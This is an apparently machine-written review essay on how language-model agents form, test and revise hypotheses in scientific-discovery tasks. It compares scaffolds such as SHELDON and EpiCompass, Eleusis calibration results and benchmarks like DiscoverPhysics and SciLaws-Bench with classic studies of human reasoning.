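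Claude Sonnet 4.5 played with no scaffold, with a four-stage plan (test single objects, test combinations, weigh the evidence, verify), or with the plan and a set of monitors. For each monitor, a smaller model rates how well the game so far fits a description, such as a rule that worked consistently and then stopped working. If the rating for that description is high enough, the scaffold shows the player a message that the rule appears to have changed and adds a stage for investigating the change.

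The table gives the results of 50 games of the hard version for each set-up. A player who answers before the change is correct, because the old rule still holds.

| Set-up | Answered before the change | Machine lit exactly three times | Machine lit again after the change | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 13 | 7 | 30, of which 22 correct | 35 |
| Plan | 3 | 14 | 33, of which 31 correct | 34 |
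| Plan and monitors | 4 | 3 | 43, of which 41 correct | 45 |

Alderete and colleagues judge reasoning only by the games in which the machine lit again. On that measure, the plan accounts for nearly all of the improvement, from 73% to 94%. They treat games with exactly three lights as a trap, in which the player answered before seeing any evidence of the change. But it is also evidence when the machine stays dark, and a player who saw A and B fail after the change and still answered "A and B" would be counted in the same group. Ignoring a contradiction like that is one of the failures the test should detect. The monitors, which check whether a rule has stopped working, cut the number of these games from 14 to 3, which suggests that some of the players had seen the rule fail.

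The paper presents this kind of revision as something current AI agents lack, but its results don't support that. In the easy version, Claude with no scaffold gave the right answer in 79 of the 81 games where the machine lit again after the change. Over all 110 games it was correct 87% of the time, compared with 77% with the plan and 89% with the plan and monitors. A player can also solve the game without considering that the rule has changed, by testing the objects again when the old pair stops working.

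Two other versions show that suggesting the right kind of hypothesis isn't always enough. In one, the correct objects light the machine only 70% of the time. The monitor for unreliable results went off in 77% of these games, yet accuracy was 73% with the full scaffold and 77% without it. In the other, the order of the objects matters, and Claude solved 20% of the games alone and 30% with the full scaffold, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

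### Scaffolds built from the two spaces

*SHELDON* (Joshi, Shethia and Lam, 2026) turns Klahr and Dunbar's theory into a general scaffold. The model keeps one map of possible hypotheses and another of possible observations, each divided into regions so that gaps are visible. In each round, it looks for new hypotheses and observations, investigates each hypothesis separately, and then looks for evidence that would distinguish between them. It refines some hypotheses and sets others aside, but can return to those later. A new observation can't refute anything until the model has come across it again, in case the first reading was a mistake.

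The map of observations is meant to capture findings that no current hypothesis explains. In one task, the model had to find out why an online shop was failing. It found that errors in charging customers began at 20:35 while testing one hypothesis, and found the message "Invalid token" while testing another. In the next round, it combined these findings and proposed a fault in the payment service.

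Joshi and colleagues compared SHELDON with other scaffolds running the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, though SHELDON also used a smaller model to write code. The first three rows of the table are percentages, and the last is a score out of 1.

| Task | Best other system | SHELDON | Without the map of observations | Without new directions after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing patients from records | 78 | 84 | 70 | 82 |
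| Finding faults in online services | 40 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 47.5 | 59.2 | 50 | 57.7 |
| Designing a small quantum circuit | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Removing the map of observations lowered every score. In diagnosis, SHELDON then scored below the best other system, so the rest of the scaffold did not help there by itself. Looking for new directions after the first round mattered much less for diagnosis and the grid puzzles than for the other two tasks. Perhaps a model trained on a lot of medical text proposes the right disease at the start or not at all.

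SHELDON also investigated more distinct ideas than a rival called Graph of States. The medians were 5 and 1.5 per patient, and 6 and 1 per service fault. But on individual tasks, the number of distinct ideas did not predict SHELDON's score. A wide search may help on average, but it can also mean the model is having trouble with a hard case.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a scaffold called EpiCompass. The scaffold keeps a tree of hypotheses and records whether each experimental result supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each one. The model uses these records to update its confidence in every hypothesis and to note what remains unexplained. When it needs a new hypothesis, it drafts four and picks one based on how well each fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction.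 It must review the whole tree before giving a final answer.

In NewtonBench, one of the three benchmarks, models try to discover altered versions of physical laws. The table shows the percentage of laws the models found with a basic scaffold that alternates reasoning and action, with the best of three comparison scaffolds (including the basic one), and with EpiCompass.

| Model | Basic scaffold | Best comparison scaffold | EpiCompass |
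|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5 | 67.0 | 72.1 |

EpiCompass helped all three models, but it seems to have improved their use of evidence more than it widened their search. Yu and colleagues classified the errors in 243 NewtonBench sessions with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share in which the model kept a belief despite recognising evidence against it fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, while the share in which it explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%.

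Tests with different numbers of drafts support the same conclusion. The same model solved 64.2% of a set of enzyme-reaction problems with the basic scaffold. EpiCompass raised this to 74.1% with one hypothesis drafted at a time and 79.0% with four. Drafting up to 16 made little further difference. Most of the gain therefore came without any choice between drafts.

### Crediting the model or its designers

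A scaffold that improves results improves the whole system, which is what matters to someone who only wants the answer. Whether the improvement is also evidence about the model depends on what the scaffold contributes.

The monitors in the changing-rule game supply the missing idea. Alderete and colleagues wrote one monitor for each way their game could depart from the instructions, so when Claude received the message that the rule had changed, the researchers, rather than Claude, had changed frame. They acknowledge that the possible ways of restructuring the hypothesis space were fixed in advance. A fairer test of the model would introduce a change that nobody had written a monitor for.

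SHELDON and EpiCompass provide a procedure instead. Neither contains the cause of a service fault or an altered law of gravity, so the hypotheses have to come from the model. The gains are evidence that the model could produce or recognise better answers than it did without the procedure. Similarly, when students were asked to list hypotheses about the RPT key, the experimenter's prompts contained nothing about the key, yet half of the students named a rule that nobody in the first study had proposed at the outset. The students seem to deserve the credit for that rule, though they might not have thought of it so soon without the prompts.

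Even a general procedure, however, contains some of its designers' judgement, such as the decisions to give unexplained observations a separate map and to have the model review its evidence before answering. A model that needs these instructions has not shown that it can recognise when to look for a new kind of explanation. One test is whether a scaffold's advantage shrinks as models improve. There is some sign of this in GPT-6 Astra's discovery games, where the Schema scaffold helped much less at maximum reasoning effort than at medium effort. But at maximum effort the model already won nearly all the games with a basic scaffold, so Schema had little room to improve the results.

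The choice of model can also matter more than the scaffold, as Ríos-García and colleagues found in a larger comparison. On NewtonBench, EpiCompass raised scores by 6 to 15 percentage points over the basic scaffold, while the best and worst models on the basic scaffold were 29 points apart. Muse Glimmer with the basic scaffold found more of the laws than either Gemini model with EpiCompass.

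## Revising a hypothesis and deciding when to commit to it

Wason's experimenter always answered truthfully, so a hypothesis that contradicted an answer had to be wrong. Real experiments can fail, so a scientist whose result contradicts a hypothesis may have good reason to doubt the result instead. The scientist also has to decide when to stop testing and announce an answer. People and models get both decisions wrong, and they sometimes keep a hypothesis too long or abandon one too soon.

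### Giving up a good idea

In 1978 Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney gave participants an artificial universe on a computer and asked them to work out its laws of motion. The universe had nine screens containing 27 objects of different shapes, sizes and brightness. Participants could fire a particle from any point in any direction and watch its path. Invisible boundaries around two-thirds of the objects deflected the particles. Half of the participants had first received long instructions on the value of falsification.

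Even so, Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt (1998) report in *When Falsification Fails* that most of them looked for confirmation. Only a few readily dropped a hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it, and those few finished the study further from the laws than they had started. Mynatt and colleagues suggested that people may need some theory, even a wrong one, before they can find any regularities in a complicated world.

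The sample was small, and the causation could also be reversed, since someone who keeps having bad ideas has more of them to drop. Garavan and colleagues therefore tested the advice in a larger universe of 55 objects. They taught ten science students to think of several hypotheses and try to disprove them, and gave ten others similar practice without that advice. After two hours of experiments, the students taught to falsify knew significantly less about the laws than the others did, although most of them said they had followed the advice nearly all the time.

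One student's mistake shows how this can happen. In this universe, a boundary deflects a particle only if the particle starts outside it. The student correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle, and tried to disprove this by firing a particle through the rectangle from inside its boundary, so the boundary could not deflect the particle. After two more shots, one of them through a grey object with no boundary, the student dropped the idea. The test had refuted only the simplest version of the idea, that the surroundings deflect every particle.

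Garavan and colleagues think the advice also overloaded students and distracted them from the goal of understanding the artificial universe, though this rests on the experimenter's impressions of a small group. The result seems to conflict with the success of "think in opposites", the instruction that helped language models find number rules, but the students' evidence was harder to interpret. They first had to work out whether a shot was a fair test, whereas a single yes or no can show that a number rule is wrong.

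Tweney later proposed that people should seek confirmation early in an investigation and disconfirmation late. According to Trickett, Trafton and Schunn, he argued that the physicist Michael Faraday had benefited from this strategy. Garavan and colleagues tried to test the proposal by giving half the students a map of the results of 25 earlier experiments, which was meant to start them at a late stage of the investigation. The students mostly ignored the map, so the experiment provides little evidence about timing.

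### Doubting the result

Scientists often have to decide whether an unexpected result is a discovery or a mistake. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 meetings of the three molecular biology laboratories that Dunbar had observed. The scientists discussed 165 experiments with 417 results, and 223 of the results (53%) differed from their predictions.

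| Unexpected results | Number | Blamed on the method | Explained by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| When first seen | 223 | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| When seen again in a follow-up | 84 | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

At first, the scientists nearly always suspected a fault in the method, such as the wrong incubation temperature. This was probably sensible, even though it looks like a way of protecting their theories. They followed up 154 of the 223 surprises, and 70 of those did not recur. In interviews, the scientists said they knew how often methods go wrong. When a surprise did recur, they usually reconsidered the theory.

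Like many of Wason's students, the biologists kept their ideas at first, but in most cases they went back to check. They did not follow up the other 69 surprises, and if any of those were real, they may have missed a discovery. We can't tell from the figures how often that happened, because nobody knew the right answers.

Fugelsang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in an experiment with 32 participants. Each participant read either a theory that made it plausible or implausible that a red pill causes happiness, or a neutral theory, and then saw the outcomes of 40 patients who had taken a red or a blue pill. Happiness was 70 percentage points more common with the red pill in the strong version of the data, and 30 points more common in the weak version. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness.

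On average, strong data raised the rating by 2.03 points when the theory was plausible and by 1.27 when it was implausible. This discounting of surprising data was significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40. The participants seem to have come to accept the surprising data as evidence accumulated, as the biologists did, although a non-significant result from 32 people doesn't show that the discounting had stopped.

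### Finding revisions in an agent's record

An AI agent leaves a written record of its tests and its comments on them, so researchers can count revisions on a larger scale. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Four of the domains mainly require the agent to carry out a procedure, such as simulating a material. Three require it to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, determine which metal ions are in a solution, or work out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning a chemical synthesis, falls in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

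To study the reasoning, the researchers took a sample of 626 records and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment. In a second pass, Claude linked related steps, such as a test and the hypothesis it addresses, or a result and the hypothesis it contradicts. The researchers then searched the resulting graph of each record for predefined patterns, including untested claims (hypotheses with no link to a test) and ignored evidence (results that lead to no later judgement or hypothesis).

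In one record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and proposed a compound containing an isopropyl group. The compound's simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted the compound anyway, arguing that simulations can be wrong. The biologists made the same kind of excuse for most of their surprises, but simulation error can't explain this mismatch. A simulation may misplace a signal slightly, but an isopropyl group always has six of these hydrogens.

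The table shows the percentage of records that contain each pattern. The figures for individual models are averages across the domains.

| Pattern | All records | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No belief ever revised | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revision after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
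| Several tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents carry out scientific work without reasoning scientifically. They add that the agents reasoned in much the same way whatever the task required. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of records in the procedural domains and in 60% of records where they had to test hypotheses.

### What the pattern counts can support

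The 68% figure is the share of records in which an agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Everything a tool returns is labelled as evidence, even a list of files or available chemicals. If an agent received 22 results in each record and had a 5% chance of not using each one, about 68% of its records would contain an unused result.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best of the three models but had the highest rate of ignored evidence. This may be because it made the most tool calls and so had more results to leave unused. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate, but it tested fewer of its hypotheses and rarely revised them. A better measure would be the share of important results that an agent ignored.

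The records behind the 26% for revision include some in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it had no need to revise. In the procedural domains, an agent may follow the right steps throughout and never have a belief to change. Claude left a contradiction unresolved in 23% of its records, GPT-4o in 24% and GPT-OSS-120B in 8%. Claude therefore had more records with a revision after a refutation than with an unresolved contradiction, though a single record can contain both. These figures are uncertain, because another passage in the paper gives the rate of revision after refutation as only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o.

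The labelling may also make the agents look worse than they were. Agents were counted as ignoring evidence or leaving claims untested when links were missing from the labelled records. Claude was instructed to leave out a link if it was unsure. It also read the records in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a case in which an agent used a result much later. Three experts reviewed 25 of the records and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links, but they were judging the links Claude had drawn, so their agreement doesn't show how many it missed.

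Nobody seems to have scored human scientists' records this way, so it is hard to say what a good rate would be. The nearest comparison is with the biologists, who considered changing their theory after 12% of unexpected results. That figure can't be compared directly with the agents' 26%, which is a percentage of whole investigations, but it does show that a low rate of immediate revision can be part of good science. Follow-ups like the biologists' are less common in the agents' records, only 7% of which contain several independent tests of one hypothesis.

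The evidence is strongest in individual cases like the isopropyl ester, where a reader can see that the agent recognised a contradiction and had no good reason to dismiss it. In another case, Claude requested a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, and then guessed at structures without using the list. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so we don't know how often newer models make such mistakes.

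### Whether a better scaffold would help

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines whether an agent completes its task. For each domain, they wrote questions that test either knowledge or reasoning, and used each model's answers to estimate its ability at both. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

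The paper takes this as evidence that better scaffolds can't repair the agents' reasoning. But the two scaffolds in the comparison were both simple and quite similar. In one, the model writes its thoughts and tool requests as a single text, and in the other it sends the requests in a structured format. Two similar scaffolds will explain little variance even if a very different one would help a lot. The percentages also concern success at the task, not revision. All the records in the pattern analysis came from the first scaffold, so the analysis can't show whether the scaffold affects how agents revise. (Two experts separately labelled 773 records by hand, using a different set of labels, and there the models did differ more than the scaffolds.)

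A further experiment gave agents part of the record from an earlier successful run. In procedural tasks, the first step or two could raise the success rate. In identifying molecules and ions and in planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two of the record, which already contained most of the reasoning. On these tasks, agents evidently needed more than a good start, but the experiment didn't include a scaffold that makes an agent deal with contradictions as they come up.

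Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*, built a scaffold that does something close to this. The agent receives a dataset and no question, and has to decide what is worth claiming. For each pattern it investigates, it writes down a main hypothesis, some alternatives, and ways the pattern could be an artefact of the data. After each analysis, it records whether the result supports, weakens or refutes each hypothesis, or is inconclusive. In one example, the agent found that reading faster reduced accuracy more for dyslexic readers than for others. The effect was statistically significant, but a robustness check was inconclusive, so the agent kept the claim and worded it cautiously.

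Across 40 datasets, the share of claims that were both well supported and valuable was 6.25 percentage points higher with this scaffold than with its closest rival. When the two sets of claims were compared directly, the scaffold's were preferred on 31 of the 40 datasets. The agents used the same model in each case, so the difference came from the scaffold. But another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did all the judging, and it may simply prefer cautious wording. The datasets also had no hidden answers to check the claims against.

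### When to announce an answer

An investigator can postpone committing to a claim by recording it as provisional, but at some point has to act on an answer. Eleusis, a card game that Robert Abbott designed in the 1950s, attaches consequences to this decision. One player invents a secret rule about which cards may be played, and the others try to discover it by playing cards. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) adapts the game for a single language model. The model holds 12 cards and plays one per turn, for up to 30 turns, and is told whether the rule allows it. On every turn, the model also states its current best hypothesis about the rule, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to make an official guess.

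There are 26 rules, such as "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even ranks". Each of 15 models (counting two reasoning settings of Gemini 3 Flash separately) played every rule three times with different shuffles, for a total of 78 rounds per model. A program counts a guess as correct if it agrees with the secret rule on every card in 100 simulated continuations of the game. So if the secret rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first accepted card was red, "only red cards" is a correct answer.

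A model revising its guess can mistake incidental patterns in the evidence for part of the rule. In one round, the rule was that ranks come in pairs, such as two sixes followed by two nines. By chance, the accepted cards had also alternated between spades and diamonds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had noticed the pairs, but its running guess also required alternating suits and limited how often each rank could appear. Each condition had some basis in the cards so far, but only the pairs were part of the rule. The children in Dunbar and Klahr's study made a similar mistake with the toy tank when they fitted a formula to the current result.

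A round is worth 31 points minus the number of turns taken, and each wrong guess costs 2 points, as Louapre defines the score. Suppose a player believes that its current rule has a probability *p* of being right. If the rule is right, guessing now instead of next turn gains 1 point. If it is wrong, guessing now costs 2. The expected gain from guessing now is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2

This is positive when *p* is more than two-thirds, so a player should guess once it is more than 67% sure.

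The calculation assumes that a player who waits will find out that a rule is wrong before guessing it, but often one more card won't reveal the mistake. If it does so only half the time, waiting saves an average of 1 point instead of 2 when the rule is wrong, and the threshold falls to 50%. So a player should wait for at most about two-thirds confidence, ignoring the fact that a round ends if the score reaches zero.

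### Confidence and accuracy

The threshold is useful only to a player whose confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the rules it gives an 80% chance will be correct. But good calibration isn't enough. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide when to guess.

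Most of the models in Eleusis were badly overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, it was often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, guessing scores an average of 1.4 points less than waiting. Most models partly compensated for this by guessing only when they reported at least 80% confidence. Gemini 3 Flash, on its low reasoning setting, guessed only a third of the time even when it reported 90%.

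The gap between 80% confidence and 20% accuracy probably exaggerates the problem, because Louapre checks the model's rule on every turn. A model that finds the right rule tends to guess it, which ends the round, while a model with the wrong rule keeps playing. Suppose a model always reports 80% confidence. In eight rounds it finds the right rule and guesses it on the first turn, and in two more it holds wrong rules for 16 turns each. It found the rule in 80% of its rounds, but its rule was right on only 8 of 40 turns, or 20%. Still, a model should lower its confidence when its rules keep turning out to be wrong.

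GPT-5.2 Pro had the opposite fault. After it first had the right rule, it waited an average of 4.6 turns before guessing. It eventually solved 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, and made only 0.13 wrong guesses per round, but it came fifth on points. Gemini 3 Pro won with 17.3 points per round, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. Louapre also calculated what each model would have scored if every rule it stated had counted as a guess, with no penalty for wrong ones. GPT-5.2 Pro would have gained more than 6 points, the most of any model, and finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5.

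Some of that waiting was reasonable, because a player may think of the right rule after three cards, when several other rules fit equally well, and can't know it is right until it has tested the others. But GPT-5.2 Pro was also slightly underconfident when it reported 80% or 90%, well above the threshold for guessing. It was still the best calibrated of the models, although waiting also improved its measured calibration, since each extra turn with the right rule counted as another accurate report.

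Whether GPT-5.2 Pro's caution was a fault depends on the penalty for a wrong guess. Gemini 3 Flash on its low setting made about one wrong guess per round and waited about two turns, so it lost roughly 4 points per round to bad timing, compared with about 4.9 for GPT-5.2 Pro. If the penalty were 3 points instead of 2 and both models played as before, each would lose about 5. With any larger penalty, GPT-5.2 Pro would lose fewer points than Gemini 3 Flash.

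In general, if the penalty is *c* for a wrong answer and 1 for each turn of delay, the break-even confidence is *c*/(*c* + 1). A scientist who would waste 20 weeks on a false result, and could check it in one, should be about 95% sure before relying on it. Louapre used a single penalty and a single set of instructions, so the scores don't show whether the models would be more careful if the penalty were larger. He also had no human players for comparison. Changing the penalty from round to round, and telling the player each time, could test whether a model's caution depends on the size of the penalty.

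## Testing discovery in worlds the training data does not describe

Suppose a model sends a few test particles past a heavy object and concludes that the force on them falls with the square of the distance. It may have inferred this from the particles' paths, or it may have recalled Newton's law of gravity and checked that the paths roughly fit. The tests and the final formula could be the same either way. Recalling the law is reasonable, since a physicist would try the inverse-square law first too. But a score achieved through recall is poor evidence of how the model would do with a law that nobody has written down.

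Researchers change the test world so that an AI system answering from memory will be wrong. The changes range from slight alterations of a known law to ones that leave little of it intact.

| Change | Example | What a model can still use from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | a "zorple" has a "zibblosity" that doubles under certain conditions | any familiar law, once the model sees past the names |
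| Altered constants or exponents | gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2 | everything about the law except a number |
| New terms | a published formula for earthquake shaking gains a term for energy lost along the way | the published part of the formula |
| Hidden objects or dimensions | invisible masses pull on the visible ones | general ideas, such as the idea of unseen mass |

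The table lists the changes from weakest to strongest, but a stronger change doesn't always make the problem harder. A doubling is easy to find whatever the quantities are called, while noisy data can easily hide a small change to an exponent.

### Nonsense words and random causes

Some of the rules in the early pilot experiment with lists of whole numbers had probably appeared in training data. The pilot's researchers, who publish as eggsyntax and ncase, planned a larger experiment to avoid this. *Numberwang* (2025) describes their plan for a program that would make a new world for every run.

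Each world contains several types of object. Some of an object's properties are numbers, and others are either present or absent. The model can perform operations on an object or have one object act on another. The program makes up all the names and chooses the causal laws at random. In the running example, a zorple may or may not be quizzleplistic and has a certain zibblosity. The model can splorficate it, and one hidden law might be that splorficating a zorple doubles its zibblosity. An automated lab assistant runs the experiments the model requests and reports the results, but gives no other help. At the end, the model might have to predict the results of new experiments or write a report with all the equations.

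Random laws guard against recall that invented names alone would allow. If a program renamed mass "zibblosity" but kept Newton's law, a model could recognise the pattern in the numbers and recall the rest. In the discussion below the post, eggsyntax therefore planned to avoid systems with the same structure as real ones. But random laws may be unrelated to one another, whereas in a real science, knowing one law often helps with guessing the next.

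The full results remain unpublished, and an overview of the project, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, still lists the write-up as forthcoming. The program's code last changed in February 2025, and eggsyntax (2024) describes it in *zorple-science* as a work in progress. The overview summarises the outcome as evidence that models can do scientific research in new toy domains, though not reliably. The overview's author now considers the question of whether models can reason in new domains settled. But other people can't tell how strong the evidence was, because the number of worlds, the names of the models and their success rates haven't been published.

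*Alien Biology* proposes generating similar worlds with adjustable complexity. Researchers could then raise the difficulty gradually and see where a model starts to fail, which is hard to do with a fixed set of hand-made problems.

### Familiar laws with one part changed

NewtonBench, one of the benchmarks on which the EpiCompass scaffold improved models' scores, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered version of a known law. The gravity example in the table above comes from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models in the original tests solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and that very slight noise in the data halved their performance. The newer models in the EpiCompass comparison scored higher even with a basic scaffold,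 though some of their tasks may have been easier.

Altering a known law partly tests whether a model can favor new data over what it learned in training. A model that relies too heavily on the inverse-square law may fit it to the data and treat the remaining errors as noise. But a model that detects the mismatch has little left to discover, because the original law already shows which quantities matter and roughly how they combine.

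PhysGym instead varies how much background knowledge the model receives with each of its 97 interactive physics problems. If a model solves a problem only when it has the background, it probably relied heavily on that knowledge. Here too, the model receives a list of named variables and has to find the formula that connects them.

### Twenty-two worlds of moving particles

Wiemann and colleagues object that scientists often have to work out which variables matter, or notice that something unseen is affecting their results. Their benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, includes these tasks in 22 simulated worlds where particles move on a plane according to a hidden law. In one world, attraction fades exponentially beyond a short distance. In another, attraction turns into repulsion and back every four units of time. A third adds a constant push in one direction, and a fourth contains ten invisible particles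 that attract the visible ones.

In each round, the agent chooses where its test particles start, how fast they move and when to measure them. In some worlds it also sets their masses or charges. The simulator returns their positions and velocities, with about 5% noise in the positions. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data. After at most 16 rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move.

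Wiemann and colleagues score an agent's predictions and explanation separately. The prediction error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions of new particles, divided by how much those positions vary. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation against a rubric that the researchers wrote for that world. To pass a world, an agent needs a prediction error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

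The researchers gave each of 11 models five attempts at every world. The table shows the seven that passed at least one.

| Model | Passed, one attempt | Passed, best of five attempts | Mean explanation score | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
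| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shows how quickly scores on this kind of test can rise, and both top models now have successors.

Opus 4.7 passed 50% of the worlds at least once in five attempts. To use those answers, a researcher would also need to know which of the five was right, and nobody could tell them that in a world with an unknown law. The relevant figure for a researcher who has to rely on one answer is 26%.

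Wiemann and colleagues interpret GPT-5.5's results as a tendency to fit the data well without necessarily understanding it. GPT-5.5's prediction error was a fifth of Opus 4.7's, but their explanation scores, 0.59 and 0.61, differed by less than the margin of error. Results from sessions with fewer rounds support the interpretation better. GPT-5.5 gave the better explanations with two, four or eight rounds, but its explanations stopped improving significantly after four, even though its predictions continued to get more accurate. Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving and were ahead with 16 rounds.

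The explanation score also depends on the wording of the rubric. In one world, the force comes from a "fractional" version of the field equation for gravity. Qwen3.5 described an ordinary inverse-square attraction and made nearly perfect predictions, with an error of 0.0005. The judge gave it half marks because it missed the fractional equation. But in two dimensions, one equation of this type produces exactly an inverse-square force, so Qwen3.5 may have had the right law and lost marks for not describing it in the rubric's terms. In another world, however, the judge gave Opus 4.7 full marks for describing an outward push that grows with distance, even though Opus didn't use the physicists' name for it.

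### Chosen experiments and random ones

To see whether the models chose useful experiments, Wiemann and colleagues also ran sessions in which a program placed the test particles at random, while the model still saw the results and proposed laws. Unlike information gain, this comparison doesn't require a list of hypotheses. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own experiments, and Opus 4.7 made better use of additional rounds. Choosing their own experiments made little difference for the open-weight models. These models may choose badly, but they may also be unable to benefit from a good experiment, since they rarely found the law from any data.

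Two attempts by Opus 4.7 at the world with alternating attraction and repulsion show how much can depend on how long a model measures the particles. In the first, it noticed that the particles' velocities rose and fell, measured them over a longer period, and concluded that the force changes with time. It submitted the right law after four rounds. In the second, it guessed from early measurements that the force was constant in time and fell in proportion to distance. It then took measurements over even shorter periods, during which the force hardly changes, so every result agreed with the guess. It submitted the wrong law after five of its 16 rounds. The short measurements were positive tests of a hypothesis that held only in the cases Opus was testing, much like the triples that Wason's students wrote down.

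Worlds with hidden structure were the hardest for both models. In their ten attempts at the world with invisible particles, neither model proposed that anything was hidden. Opus 4.7 assumed that the visible particles pulled more strongly, while GPT-5.5 explained the extra pull with other kinds of force. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 measured a force near the particles that was 6.7 times as strong as its law predicted, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

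Another world has 30 fixed particles of three kinds, one of which repels the test particles instead of attracting them. All ten attempts ended with a law in which every particle exerts the same force. Like the children who kept treating the toy tank's number as a count, the models adjusted details within the wrong kind of hypothesis. But in at least two attempts, the model had worked out from the data that the particles differed, then discarded the idea as overfitting, which means mistaking noise for a pattern.

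Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 read 50 failed attempts at the 11 worlds they have made public and name the main cause of each failure. For this analysis, an attempt counted as failed if its predictions were too inaccurate, however good its explanation was.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
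| Experiments did not separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Program did not match the model's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored signs of a poor fit | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too early | 3 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 was classifying its own failures, and it had to choose one cause even where several contributed. Still, 15 of the 50 failures were mainly due to faults in the submitted program. In the world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the law on four attempts but failed them because its program mishandled a particle heading straight for the centre. A physicist would say it had discovered the law. The pass rates therefore understate discovery somewhat, especially for GPT-5.5.

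### Published formulas with a new term

Huang and colleagues built SciLaws-Bench from real science instead of invented physics. It has 118 problems from six disciplines, each with a dataset and one or more published formulas that describe the data. They tested 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, at medium reasoning effort.

Every problem comes in two versions. In the "real" version, the model receives the scientific data and tries to find a formula that predicts unseen data better than the best published one. In the "parallel" version, the model investigates a simulator whose hidden law is a modified published formula. AI agents proposed several variants of the formula, and a judge picked one that was simple and physically plausible. The researchers then fitted its constants to the original data and added noise based on the scatter in the real measurements. The model starts with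 no observations here and can run up to ten batches of experiments, which give it about as many data points as it would get in the real version.

In the parallel version, another language model compares the submitted formula with the hidden law and chooses one of five scores.

| Score | What the model has found |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing relevant, or an invalid formula |
| 25 | the relevant variables or the general trend |
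| 50 | the published formula |
| 75 | the published formula and most of the new terms |
| 100 | the complete hidden law |

GPT-6 averaged 72 out of 100, followed by Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-5.5 at 58. A model that always found the published formula but never detected the change would score 50, so these averages can look better than they are. GPT-6 found the complete law in 42% of the problems, so it must have averaged just over 50 on the rest, roughly what the published formula earns alone. Across all 14 models, the average share of complete laws was only 12% to 13%.

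The count of complete laws is less certain than the average score. Five experts scored a sample of 135 answers. The judge's score matched their consensus on two-thirds of the sample and was almost never more than one level off. The judge may therefore have given 100 to some answers that deserve 75, and 75 to some that deserve 100.

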